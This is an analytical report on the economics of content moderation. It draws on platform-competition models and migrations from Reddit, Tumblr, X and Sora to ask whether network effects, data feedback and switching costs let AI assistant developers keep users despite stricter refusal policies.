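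Rendo finds that if network effects are strong, the mainstream platform's most profitable policy is stricter than the one that is best for society. A law requiring an even stricter policy could then increase the total amount of unsafe content. For example, suppose a new rule removes 100 harmful posts a day from the mainstream platform. If the 20 people who wrote them move to the fringe and each post six a day there, the total rises from 100 to 120. The mainstream platform has lost 20 users but pleased its advertisers, and it doesn't bear the harm from the extra posts.

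This leakage is worse than in Sasaki and Langbort's worked example, where the news source had to become more honest to bring followers with it. People who were willing to join the fringe anyway face no such constraint.

Madio and Quinn also find that a platform can moderate too much even without a rival. This happens when unsafe content matters a great deal to advertisers and very little to users. In both models, a company's readiness to enforce a strict rule is weak evidence that the rule prevents harm, because the company's customers may simply like the rule.

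### A dominant platform that profits from harm

Banchio and colleagues model two platforms that can show content that makes users worse off but keeps them on the platform for longer, such as posts that encourage compulsive scrolling. Both platforms earn more when users spend more time on them, so both have an incentive to show this content. One is an incumbent that every user would prefer if both showed the same mix of content. The paper calls users rational if they take the harm into account when choosing a platform, and naive if they ignore it.

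What happens depends on the share of rational users. The following figures come from one of the paper's numerical examples.

| Rational users | Harmful share on the incumbent | Harmful share on the entrant | Who goes where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 8% | 100% | 18% | Rational users choose the entrant, naive users the incumbent |
| About 8% to 14% | varies | varies | Naive users choose the incumbent, most rational users the entrant |
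| Above about 14% | 46% | 0% | Everyone chooses the incumbent |

When few users are rational, the incumbent gives up on them and shows the naive users only harmful content. The entrant gets the rational users, but because they have no better alternative, it adds harmful content until the platform is barely worth using for them. When the share of rational users is in the middle range, neither platform has a settled best choice, so in the model both vary their content at random.

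Once more than about 14 per cent of users are rational, they are worth keeping. The incumbent then limits harmful content just enough to keep them, which benefits everyone else too. The entrant has no users, but without it the incumbent could raise the share of harmful content from 46 to 70 per cent and still keep the rational users. This protection depends on both groups getting the same treatment. If the platform can sort users, for example by age, a group with few rational members gets the worst content even if the population as a whole has many.

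For Sasaki and Langbort, a better product allowed the dominant platform to be strict, but here it allows the incumbent to be lax, because harmful content is profitable. An advantage over rivals allows a company to be stricter or more lax than its users want, and predicting which requires knowing how the company makes money.

#### Interoperability

Regulators sometimes try to reduce such an advantage through interoperability. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, describes a requirement that users of one platform be able to interact with users of another, which would eliminate the network effects that favour the incumbent. The European Union's Digital Markets Act contains such a requirement, but it currently covers messaging services, not social media feeds.

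In the model, making the entrant more attractive improves the incumbent's behaviour at first, then suddenly worsens it. In an example with 10 per cent rational users, a slightly better entrant forces the incumbent to cut its harmful share from 61 to 60 per cent. If the entrant improves any further, the incumbent gives up more to keep the rational users than it gains from them. Just past that point, the incumbent shows only harmful content about 80 per cent of the time, and its average harmful share jumps above 90 per cent.

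Removing the advantage completely can give the best result, with no harmful content on either platform, but only if enough users are rational. If both platforms were as good as the incumbent in this example and users split evenly between them, about 63 per cent of users would have to be rational. If fewer were, either platform would gain by giving up the rational users to attract all the naive ones.

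Interoperability therefore works best when users already punish harmful content. A limit on harmful content also helps if it applies to both platforms. In the example behind the table, a cap of 80 per cent would lower the share of rational users needed to restrain the incumbent from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent, because the incumbent would gain less by abandoning those users. The cap has this effect even though a restrained incumbent's level of harmful content, 46 per cent, is already well below it.

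Switching costs work in a similar way. The 2025 version replaces naive users with "captive" ones, who stay with the incumbent whatever it shows them. If most users are captive, the incumbent exploits them and lets the others leave, but if few are, it behaves well enough to keep everyone. Making it easier to leave can therefore increase the incumbent's market share.

### What carries over to a private chat

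In most of these models, a rule attracts users by removing other people's posts that they don't want to see. A private chat with an AI model has no posts from other people. Someone who never asks for erotic fiction doesn't see it when others do, and so gains nothing directly when the developer refuses them. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* includes this as an extreme case. If a platform could filter each user's feed perfectly, nobody would see an unwelcome post, and it would not need to ban anyone to keep its other users. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues' finding that a ban can enlarge the audience does not apply to private chats.

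The chain of departures that ruined platform A in the 1,000-person example cannot happen either, since each user an assistant refuses decides alone whether to leave. But a lax assistant can serve its first customer just as well as its millionth, so it does not need a crowd of banned users to get started. The strict provider therefore lacks the protection that A had when B was too small to be worth joining.

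These conclusions change if an assistant's output reaches other people. Grok's "undressing" images spread on X to people who had never asked for them, including some of the people pictured. Refusing to make such images can protect customers who did not make the request.

Brand safety can matter even in a private chat. Madio and Quinn assume in their main model that an advertiser's loss does not depend on how many users saw the content, because a scandal can spread far beyond those users. One widely shared screenshot could hurt a company that advertised next to an assistant's answers and, arguably, a company that put its own name on a chatbot built with someone else's model. Such customers may pay for a stricter assistant even if ordinary users do not.

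Liu and colleagues found that subscriptions make a platform stricter because readers will pay more for a cleaner feed. That result may not carry over to AI assistants, though the source of revenue will still matter. A subscriber to an assistant would need another reason to value refusals, such as a child using the same account.

Banchio and colleagues' basic model doesn't require content from other users, and they find the same kinds of outcome when they add network effects. The model could therefore apply to an assistant that kept people talking by flattering them. Rational users might then choose a stricter assistant for their own good. But the incumbent in the model is tempted because it earns more when people stay longer, and a developer that charges a flat monthly fee does not. For assistants, the nearest equivalent of interoperability would be a right to take one's stored history to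 a rival. This would also reduce the incumbent's advantage, and its effect on the incumbent's behaviour would be just as uncertain.

| Model | When strict rules survive | Source of revenue | Does it need other users' content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* | The remaining users don't want to follow the people banned, or the rival is too small to satisfy them | None specified; the platform wants as many users as possible | Yes |
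| Liu and colleagues | Users care more about reading than posting | Advertising or subscriptions | Yes |
| Madio and Quinn | Advertisers' fear of unsafe content outweighs any loss of audience; competition helps only if users dislike such content enough | Advertising | For users' dislike of unsafe content, yes; for brand safety, no |
| Rendo | Network effects are strong, in which case rules may be stricter than is good for society | Advertising | Yes |
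| Banchio and colleagues | Enough users take harm into account, and the incumbent's advantage is large enough to keep the others too | Users' time, sold to advertisers | No |

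## Check the predictions against social networks

Reddit, Tumblr and Twitter have each changed their rules sharply enough to show how users react. The models allow for several outcomes. If few users care about the banned material, a small committed group leaves and everyone else stays. If the material was a main reason for visiting, the platform loses a large share of its users. If the rules become too lax, it loses people who dislike what others now post. Each outcome has occurred, but no case isolates the effect of the rule change, because app stores, new owners and elections were affecting users at the same time.

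### Two communities that left Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of discussion boards called subreddits. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two subreddits whose members moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum supporting Donald Trump, from posting there. In November 2017, it banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believed their looks condemned them to loneliness.

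Leaders of both communities set up replacements, thedonald.win and incels.co. The moderators of r/The_Donald had built theirs the year before and advertised it at the top of the subreddit. The members therefore had someone to organise a joint move, unlike the ten colleagues in the messaging example.

The study compares posts and comments on Reddit in the 120 days before the move with those on the new site in the 120 days after it.

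| | Posters before | Posters after | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The new site for r/The_Donald had 48 per cent as many posters as the subreddit, and the new site for r/Incels had 13 per cent as many, but some of those people had not posted on the subreddits. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 usernames between r/The_Donald and its new site, or 11 per cent of the subreddit's posters, and 286 between r/Incels and its new site, or 1.6 per cent. Others will have moved under a new name. The share who moved and kept posting is therefore probably between 11 and 48 per cent for r/The_Donald, and between 2 and 13 per cent for r/Incels.

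The people who moved had been unusually active. By the study's averages, the matched 11 per cent of users had written about 37 per cent of r/The_Donald's posts, and the matched 1.6 per cent had written about a quarter of r/Incels' posts. The move does not seem to have made them keener, since the typical matched user posted 43 per cent less on thedonald.win than on Reddit, and 31 per cent less on incels.co.

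Total posts held up much better than the number of posters, at 90 per cent of the old total for r/The_Donald and 115 per cent for r/Incels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues still conclude that Reddit's measures reduced posting, because they estimate the sudden change at the time of the move after allowing for trends. By that estimate, daily posts fell by 55 per cent of their earlier average in one community and 73 per cent in the other.

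Posting then grew on both new sites. The protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 may explain much of the growth on thedonald.win. r/Incels had been growing so fast that it would probably have produced more than 411,000 posts if Reddit had left it alone, so Reddit may have prevented a good deal of posting. But measured against past volume, leakage was close to complete within four months.

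Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a Google tool to score the toxicity of posts mentioning each community's fixations, such as "leftists" or "feminism". After the move, the toxic share of these posts jumped by 42 per cent of its earlier average in the Trump community and did not change significantly in the incel one. Both communities attracted far fewer newcomers than before. The researchers leave open whether a smaller but more toxic community does less harm.

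The study followed only one destination per community, so these figures may understate leakage. After the r/Incels ban, for instance, an older subreddit, r/Braincels, reportedly became popular before Reddit banned it too.

These cases fit the prediction that a small committed group leaves. Even though a replacement site was ready and leaders urged them to move, at least half of r/The_Donald's posters and most of r/Incels' did not keep posting on the new site. Reddit offered them many other communities. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research which found that users who left after a round of bans in 2015 went to sites such as Voat, which struggled to match Reddit's variety.

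### Tumblr's ban on adult content

The blogging network Tumblr tolerated pornography for years. In November 2018 Apple removed the Tumblr app from the App Store because of images of child sexual abuse. Two weeks later Tumblr announced that it would ban all adult content from 17 December (Fortune, 2018).

People often say that Tumblr lost nearly 30 per cent of its traffic because of the ban. The figure goes back to estimates by Similarweb, a firm that measures the use of websites and apps from outside. The Mary Sue traced a first-month loss of nearly 20 per cent to a report by Plinner, a Hungarian rival that wanted to host what Tumblr had banned. Plinner took its numbers from Similarweb. By 7 March 2019, PiunikaWeb (2019) was quoting a report that made the same claim.

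The many reports of Tumblr's traffic loss rest on a single set of estimates, from Similarweb. Its February estimate brought the loss to 29 per cent, according to PinkNews' *Tumblr suffers 150 million drop in traffic after porn ban* (2019). On 14 March, Liao's article for The Verge, *After the porn ban, Tumblr users have ditched the platform as promised* (2019), gave the loss as 30 per cent of web traffic. Madio and Quinn cite that article for "nearly 30%" in the 2020 version of their paper.

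The 29 per cent figure also compares a 31-day month with a 28-day month, so the drop in the daily average is smaller.

| Month | Estimated visits | Visits per day | Change per day since December |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 521 million | 16.8 million | |
| January 2019 | 437 million | 14.1 million | −16% |
| February 2019 | 369.5 million | 13.2 million | −21% |

Even 21 per cent is an uncertain measure of the ban's effect. The ban was in force for half of December, which may have lowered the starting point, while the publicity may have raised it. The estimates cover the website, and The Next Web's *Tumblr traffic dropped by nearly 100M views* (2019) notes that the app returned to the App Store before the end of 2018, so some iPhone users may have gone back to the app.

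Tumblr was also in trouble before the ban. The Week's *The sad decline of Tumblr* reports that growth, traffic and new posts were already well down. The Conversation lists other upheavals: Verizon had bought Tumblr's parent company in 2017, the founder had left, and a 2018 American law had made website operators liable for sex trafficking and sex work on their sites.

Still, one would expect a large loss, given how people used Tumblr. In *Pornography consumption in Social Media*, Coletto, Aiello and colleagues (2016) studied a sample of 130 million Tumblr users and found that 22 per cent consumed adult content, meaning they followed, liked or shared the blogs that produced it. On the photo-sharing site Flickr, the share was 5 per cent. The producers made up only about 0.1 per cent of Tumblr's follower network.

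IFLScience compared the 22 per cent with the lost traffic, and the two numbers almost match after the correction for days. The match is partly luck, because the 22 per cent measures people and the traffic figure measures visits. Someone who followed one adult blog and fifty others counts as a consumer of pornography but had plenty of reasons to stay, while a few people who came mainly for pornography could have accounted for many visits.

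Tumblr's experience supports the prediction that a platform loses a large share of its users when it bans one of its main uses, although Tumblr still had roughly four-fifths of its daily visits after the first two months. Similarweb's totals don't show how much of the lost activity moved to other platforms.

### Gab, Parler and Truth Social

These three networks presented themselves as defenders of free speech, with laxer rules than Twitter's. Parler reached the top of Apple's download chart after the November 2020 American election. In January 2021, after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler never regained its momentum, but its failure is poor evidence about demand for lax rules because people could not use it at all for several weeks.

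Truth Social comes closer to Sasaki and Langbort's model, in which a popular source moves to a platform without rules. Twitter banned Trump in January 2021, when he had about 88 million followers, and his company opened Truth Social the next year. Outside estimates in 2024 put Truth Social's audience at around 5 million people a month, or about 6 per cent of his Twitter following. The comparison is crude, since many of the 88 million were opponents, journalists or people abroad, and Twitter restored his account in late 2022. But it suggests that even a very famous source takes only a small part of its audience to a new platform.

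The evidence is less clear on what happens to the people who do move. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* cites one study in which users banned from Twitter went to Gab and became more active and more toxic. It also cites studies in which communities removed from Reddit and YouTube shrank overall.

All three networks fit the pattern of a small, committed group, and none has come close to Twitter's size. Politics is the main confounder, because someone who joined Truth Social may have wanted Trump's posts or the company of his supporters and cared little about the rules.

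### Leaving X because of lax rules

Elon Musk promised looser moderation when he bought Twitter in 2022. The main alternatives for people who disliked the result were Mastodon, Bluesky and Meta's Threads. If lax rules drive users away, these networks should have gained users.

Threads reached 500 million monthly users in June 2026, according to *Meta's Threads app now has half a billion monthly users* (Bell, 2026). In October Mark Zuckerberg told investors that it had overtaken X, but Meta published no number to support this (Ehsan, 2026, *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X*). Similarweb also puts Threads ahead, with an estimated 66 per cent or so more monthly users than X, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*. Combined with Meta's 500 million, that ratio would put X at around 300 million.

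Strict rules explain little of this growth. Threads users sign in with an Instagram account, so Meta could recruit from Instagram's huge network. Meta also loosened its rules in January 2025, and Threads kept growing.

Bluesky is a better test, because many people joined it specifically to get away from X. Its size depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure of Bluesky's size | Number |
|---|---|
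| Registered accounts, 2 December 2026 | 48.0 million |
| Monthly users of the app, last quarter of 2024 | 22.1 million |
| Monthly users of the app, second quarter of 2026 | 10.7 million |
| Accounts active on 24 October 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Accounts that posted on 24 October 2026 | 0.46 million |

The count of registered accounts comes from bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*, the single-day figures from bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers* (2026), and the monthly figures from Similarweb. Registrations have kept rising even as monthly use of the app has halved. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) notes that outside firms can only estimate such data, but that even with three times the estimated number of users, Bluesky would be about a tenth of the size of Threads or X. Mastodon is smaller than Bluesky.

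Most people who tried Bluesky kept using X, as the earlier figures on academics also showed. *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center tracked 500 "news influencers", who comment on the news to audiences of 100,000 or more. The share with a Bluesky account rose from 21 per cent before the 2024 election to 43 per cent by March 2025. But three-quarters of the left-leaning influencers still had an X account, and 83 per cent of all influencers on X posted there at least four days a week. Almost half of the influencers on Bluesky did not post there regularly.

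Some writers who had left X are coming back. Birchler (2026), in *Why does this chart just go down?*, quotes an account of two who would rather not use X but feel that their businesses require it, which is an example of the network effect.

Politics again makes the effect of the rules hard to isolate. In Pew's data, 69 per cent of left-leaning influencers had joined Bluesky, compared with 15 per cent of right-leaning ones. The left-leaning influencers who joined may have been reacting to Musk's politics or to the election result as much as to moderation.

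A survey gives some idea of how often such motives matter. In *Reflecting on 1,000 Social Media Journeys*, Solomonik, Ruiz and Heuer (2026) asked 1,000 Americans which networks they had used and why they had moved between them. A quarter of the moves away from Twitter were due to discomfort, and half of those, or about one move in eight, had to do with the change of leadership, which covers more than rules. Across all networks, a fifth of moves were simply to a more popular network. Participants could also report a move while still using the old network.

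The evidence from X therefore supports the prediction that lax rules can drive people away, but the effect looks modest. Those who left were mostly on one side of politics, most kept their X accounts, and Bluesky has since lost about half of the monthly users it had at its peak.

### What share of users cares?

The share of users a platform loses after a ban depends on what share use the banned material and how many of those then leave. The share who use it varies widely between products. On the figures from Coletto and colleagues, a ban on adult content would have affected more than four times as large a share of users on Tumblr as on Flickr. If half of the affected users had left each platform, Tumblr would have lost 11 per cent of its users and Flickr 2.5 per cent.

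Half is probably a high estimate for a general-purpose network. Users of r/The_Donald lost their whole community on Reddit, a much greater loss than one kind of post, yet at most 48 per cent of its posters moved to the replacement. These famous cases also exaggerate the typical loss, because journalists and researchers have little reason to study a rule change that nobody minded.

However, counting accounts can understate a loss. If the users who leave are as active as the matched users of r/The_Donald, a platform that loses 2 per cent of its users could lose 7 per cent of its activity. A developer that charges by use should therefore weight users by how much they use the product.

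An AI developer can estimate the first share from its own logs by counting the users who make the requests it plans to refuse and measuring how much of their use those requests make up. It has to be more careful about the second share, because Reddit and Tumblr users who stayed often had friends or other communities to stay for.

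## Identify the network effects of the AI product

To see whether anything in an AI product has the same effect as friends and communities had on Reddit and Tumblr, one can ask whether a typical user would lose anything if half the other users left tomorrow.

If half of Facebook's users left overnight, those who stayed would be worse off because half of their friends might be gone. But someone who asks an AI assistant how to descale a kettle would get the same answer the day after half its users left. A smaller user base could still hurt that person in the long run, because the developer would have less data to learn from and less money for its next model. These effects, data feedback and economies of scale, are slow and don't usually make users wait for one another before leaving.

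### Private chats, group chats and shared work

A private assistant has no direct network effect. By October 2026, practical advice made up 28.1 per cent of requests to ChatGPT, writing 21 per cent and coding help 4.6 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). People can do all of these tasks without anyone else using ChatGPT. Even when they draft an email with it, the recipient can use Gemini or no assistant at all.

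OpenAI has tried to add a network effect to ChatGPT. In November 2025 it launched group chats worldwide, in which up to 20 people could talk to one another and to ChatGPT (MacRumors, 2025). A member loses something if the others leave, but the group can agree in the chat itself to move somewhere else. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, makes this point about networks in general. Buyers and sellers on Craigslist, a classified advertisements site, don't know each other and have no way to arrange a joint move. People on a Zoom call already know each other, so Zoom's network protects it much less.

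According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, the company wanted a simpler product, so nobody has been able to start or join a group chat since 9 July 2026. OpenAI would probably have kept the feature if it had seen a strong network effect forming.

OpenAI's newer features are for shared work. Since August 2026, users have been able to share scheduled tasks, but according to *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the recipient sets up an independent copy, which presumably keeps running if the sender leaves. Space, launched in September, is closer to having a network effect. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, compares it to Google Drive because a team and its AI agents keep their files there and edit them together. A user who left Space while the team stayed would lose touch with the team's work.

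A team is small, however, and usually has a manager or an IT department that chooses software for everyone. The ten colleagues who were stuck on messaging service A would not be stuck if their employer could move them all together. A strict provider may therefore lose whole teams at once when a refusal annoys the person who signs the contract.

Some of the collaboration also takes place on other companies' networks. The September launches let people use ChatGPT within Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the event. Claude connects to Teams too. A group that talks in Teams can change its assistant and keep all its conversations, so the network effect there protects Microsoft.

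### Sora, an AI product with friends in it

OpenAI went furthest with Sora, an app released in autumn 2025 in which people made short AI videos and shared them in a feed. If half the users of such an app leave, the rest lose half the videos and half their audience. If Sora had succeeded, it would have given OpenAI the kind of protection that Sasaki and Langbort's dominant platform has.

Sora reached the top of the American App Store, and people downloaded it more than 12 million times, but most soon stopped using it. The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that fewer than 8 per cent of users were still active after 30 days, compared with over 30 per cent for top consumer apps (Moore and Moore, 2025, *State of Consumer AI 2025*, a review for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz). New downloads fell by 32 per cent in December 2025, a month when most apps do well (Engadget, 2026, *OpenAI is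 shutting down its Sora video generation app*).

Sora peaked at about one million users and then fell to 500,000, while the app cost around a million dollars a day, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. These user counts are presumably daily, because Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports that Sensor Tower counted 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March.

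Sora's closure is weak evidence about network effects, since OpenAI also had copyright problems and wanted the computing power for coding and business products. The retention estimate is better evidence because it predates the decision to close Sora. Moore and Moore conclude that Sora did well as a creative tool and less well as a social app. Network effects work against a newcomer, and people could post Sora videos on TikTok or Instagram, where their friends already were.

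Another difficulty with making an assistant social is that much of what people tell it is not meant for an audience. In June 2025, Meta's AI app drew attention because older users were accidentally publishing their conversations in its public feed.

### Apps, characters and developer tools

A store of third-party apps could create an indirect network effect, as games do for a console. OpenAI first tried this with the GPT Store, announced in November 2023. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Chatbot App Store Is Off to a Slow Start* that some developers were disappointed by the lack of customers four months later. In October 2025 the company tried again with apps that run inside ChatGPT, such as Spotify and the property site Zillow.

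Developers built many apps for AI assistants, but most users did not adopt them. At the start of May 2026, ChatGPT had almost 900 apps and Claude had 353 similar "connectors", according to Digiday's *Retailers are rushing to build AI apps*. An executive at Alpic, which builds such apps, called adoption "pretty low" and said people didn't know the store existed. A user who asked ChatGPT for cosmetics advice would see Sephora's app only if they had already found and installed it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) adds that partner companies had limited what their apps could do.

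In September 2026 OpenAI announced fuller apps that ChatGPT recommends during conversations, which addresses the problem of finding them. It also began letting subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in about 15 other companies' products. Both changes could strengthen the indirect effect, since companies have more reason to join a service with 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether either change will do so.

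A popular app store helps its owner keep users only if rival assistants lack the same apps. Alpic builds for both ChatGPT and Claude. If most developers do the same, a user who switches assistants will find the same shops and travel sites on the new one.

On platforms such as Character.AI, by contrast, some users write characters and others chat with them. Hagiu and Wright treat content that users make for each other, such as TripAdvisor reviews and Spotify playlists, as a source of ordinary network effects, which can be "quite powerful". If half the users of a character platform left, their existing characters might remain, but the other half would lose any characters the departed users would have written later.

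A ban by such a platform can therefore drive away more than the banned group, as in the example with 1,000 people, where other users also left because they had enjoyed the group's posts. A ban on romantic characters may drive away their authors, and then readers who also liked those authors' other work. The effect is weaker if an author can easily copy a character to a rival platform and keep it on both.

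If half the programmers whose software sends requests to a model stopped using it, the rest would notice no immediate change, but over time they would have fewer tutorials and add-ons. Katz and Shapiro describe a similar shortage of mechanics for foreign cars. But some tutorials and add-ons work with several models. For example, OpenAI has published the code of the framework behind its coding agent, Codex, and Codex plug-ins support MCP, an open standard for connecting models to other software.

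A company that customises a model is more closely tied to it. Hagiu notes that the customised model improves as more of the company's employees use it, but none of those improvements reach the general model. An employee would therefore be worse off if half the staff stopped using it, but not if customers elsewhere did. For the company as a whole, losing these improvements would be a cost of switching to another model.

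### How much a product gains from its users' data

Even if assistants have few direct network effects, a leader might keep its users because it has more of them to learn from. Hagiu and Wright model this with an incumbent and an entrant that compete for the same users in every period. Each product has a basic value, plus a value from learning that grows with past use until the firm has learned all it can. The firms set prices, and either may sell at a loss to gain data.

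Let *q* be how much better the entrant's product would be without any learning. The entrant wins if

*q* ≥ Δ

where Δ is the incumbent's average value from learning over all future periods minus the entrant's, calculating each average as if that firm won every period. Later periods count for less.

Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can, which is worth 10 points to each user. The entrant has learned nothing but would gain 2.5 points in each of the next four periods if it won the users. If each period counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the entrant's weighted average is 7.7 points, so Δ is about 2.3. The table shows how this changes with the entrant's learning curve.

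| Entrant's learning curve | Head start the entrant needs in basic value (Δ) |
|---|---|
| Reaches 10 points in 4 periods | 2.3 |
| Reaches 10 points in 20 periods | 6.0 |
| Reaches 13 points in 4 periods | none |

The entrant can win while its product is still far behind because it can afford to charge low prices until it catches up. But if both products are free and neither firm can pay people to use them, users compare only today's products, and the entrant in all three rows needs a lead of 10 points. This case is relevant because many people use assistants without paying, although a rival can still offer a better model or higher limits on its free plan.

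#### Learning across users and learning about one user

A firm wins under the same condition whether it learns across users or about each user separately, but the two kinds of learning keep users from leaving in different ways.

If an assistant learns only across users, its current users benefit even from past use by people who have since left. Hagiu and Wright call this a dynamic network effect. It does not trap users the way the ten colleagues were trapped, because each user can choose whichever product is better today and change again next month, regardless of what others choose.

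If the AI product learns only about the individual user, that user's switching cost grows with every month of use. This kind of learning is less profitable for the winning firm, because users who think ahead know that switching will be harder later and demand a better price now.

Learning across users and learning about each user can together keep people on a worse assistant, even when its rival is also free. Because an assistant learns about its user, people want to pick one and stay with it. They then prefer the one they expect others to use, since that use will improve it. Suppose two new assistants, A and B, can each gain 4 points from learning across users and 3 points from one period of learning about each user, and everyone expects the others to choose A. Under Hagiu and Wright's formula, B may need a lead equal to the smaller of the two values, discounted by one period. With a discount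 factor of 0.9, that is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. If either kind of learning is worth nothing, B needs no lead. By the same logic, letting users take their stored history to a rival would weaken this network effect as well as the switching cost.

#### Is the feedback strong for AI assistants?

The leader has a larger advantage in other models, where firms learn by trial and error while users choose between them by reputation. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) found in simulations that even a small data advantage led to a large difference in market share. Earlier research on a single firm learning alone had found that a little extra data hardly helps. *Competing Bandits* (2020) describes a "death spiral", in which a firm that serves users slightly worse while it experiments loses users and therefore the data it needs to improve.

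Unlike those firms, AI developers can learn from sources other than their own users. Hagiu points out that buying data is easier than acquiring users, and that public data sets and open models make it harder to build a lead that rivals can't overcome. Chats also give a less clear signal than clicks on search results, because a user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up. Developers therefore ask people to rate answers or choose between two. They probably learn more from the use of coding tools, since a program either passes its tests or fails them.

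Gemini and Claude gained on ChatGPT in early 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), even though ChatGPT had the most users to learn from. The followers therefore do not seem to be in a death spiral. Data feedback may still have helped OpenAI, but other advantages outweighed it.

How much a refusal policy weakens a developer's data advantage depends on how much the developer would learn from the users it might lose. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), which is mainly about robotics, stresses how long a firm keeps learning from additional use. Once a developer learns little from additional use, losing 2 per cent of a billion users makes almost no difference, because it still learns from the other 980 million. Most of the lost data would concern requests it doesn't want to fulfil, but data on borderline requests could help it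 train a model to refuse less often by mistake.

### Scale, brand and default placement

A leader has other protections that people often call network effects, such as economies of scale. A $1 billion training run costs $1 per user for a developer with a billion users and $20 per user for one with 50 million. The leader also earns more from the same improvement. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) gives the example of a capability that raises engagement by 5 per cent, which brings in more revenue for a firm with more users. The leader can therefore justify spending more on its next model.

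A well-known brand helps because someone who has heard of only one assistant never compares refusal policies. Default placement has a similar effect. Google can put Gemini in Chrome, in Gmail and on Android phones, where people come across it without looking for an assistant. But default placement does not guarantee use. Moore and Moore quote an estimate that only about 2 per cent of weekly users were using AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google Search, in late 2025.

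All three can let a strict provider refuse more and still keep its users, as the quality gap did in Sasaki and Langbort's model. But the lax provider may just as well be the one that has them. Grok is built into X, so X's users can reach a laxer assistant without installing anything.

### Where the platform models apply

| Product | What a user loses if half the others leave tomorrow | Is the premise of strong network effects true? |
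|---|---|---|
| Private assistant | Nothing | No |
| Group chats and shared files | Close contacts, if they are among those who leave | Only within a group, which can agree to move |
| Store of third-party apps | Little at first, then some of the apps | Not so far, and not while developers build for several assistants |
| User-made characters | Future work by the authors who leave | Largely |
| Social video app | Half the videos and half the audience | Yes, but Sora never grew large enough to benefit |
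| Developer tools | Almost nothing | No |

For a private assistant, the network benefit *n* in the earlier inequality is zero, so a user's decision to leave does not depend on what other users do. A developer that makes its refusal policy slightly stricter should therefore lose slightly more users. On a social network, the same change might drive nobody away until a few users leave and prompt the rest to follow.

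This makes the loss easier to measure in advance. A developer can apply a stricter policy to a random 1 per cent of its users for a few months and compare their departure rate with everyone else's. On a social network, such a trial would understate the loss, because users in the trial would stay for friends outside it. For a private assistant, the result should roughly hold for the whole user base, except that a small trial won't reproduce the publicity of an announcement, which could drive away people who had never met a refusal.

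## Measure switching costs and the use of several assistants

Users of a private assistant may face switching costs even though they have no friends there to stay for. These costs help a developer keep its existing users and can make developers compete harder for new ones.

### Old users stay, new users choose

Klemperer explains that sellers compete hard for a customer's first purchase because it gives them power over that customer later. They may offer new customers low prices and then charge high prices once those customers are locked in, as when a company sells a printer below cost and makes its money on the ink. An AI developer could similarly attract users with a permissive assistant, then refuse more requests after they have stored a year of conversations.

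Usually, though, a developer applies the same rules to old and new adult users. Farrell and Klemperer discuss the equivalent case for prices, where a firm must charge everyone the same. A firm with more existing customers sets a higher price, because it earns more from them than from winning new ones. This "fat-cat" effect helps smaller firms win customers, so large market shares tend to shrink and small ones to grow. If a strict rule saves a developer legal trouble, the developer with the most locked-in users may likewise choose a stricter rule than new users would accept.

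Suppose a developer has 1,000 users. Every month 5 per cent of them stop using its assistant for unrelated reasons, and 50 newcomers replace them. The developer then adopts a stricter rule. Existing users lose 2 points from the rule but would lose 5 by moving, so none leaves because of it. But half of the newcomers now choose a lax rival that is otherwise just as good. After a year the developer has 770 users, and the number eventually settles at 500. If the rule puts off only 2 per cent of newcomers, the number settles at 980. In both cases, a survey of departing users would find nobody who left because of the rule.

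Switching costs also increase the profit a developer loses when it puts off a newcomer. If each user brings in $1 of profit a month and 95 per cent of users stay each month, a newcomer is worth about $20 in total. If higher switching costs raise that share to 98 per cent, a newcomer is worth $50, and the developer has more reason to drop a rule that puts newcomers off.

Economists disagree about whether this pressure outweighs the temptation to exploit existing customers. The traditional view is that switching costs weaken competition overall. But *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) found that adding switching costs may lower prices in a model where products differ and customers are only partly locked in. *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices* (Cabral, 2008) argues that this holds fairly generally as long as the costs are low.

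A real case in Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* points the other way. When American businesses became able to keep their toll-free numbers while changing telephone companies, AT&T and MCI cut their prices, especially on large contracts, where customers had presumably been most locked in. The market was growing rapidly at the time, so an influx of new customers does not guarantee that firms will stop exploiting existing ones.

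For AI assistants, the outcome depends on how large the costs are.

### What a user would lose by leaving

The most distinctive switching cost is losing the assistant's memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can use past chats, saved facts, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. A new assistant starts without any of this. The table lists the main switching costs and a way to measure each.

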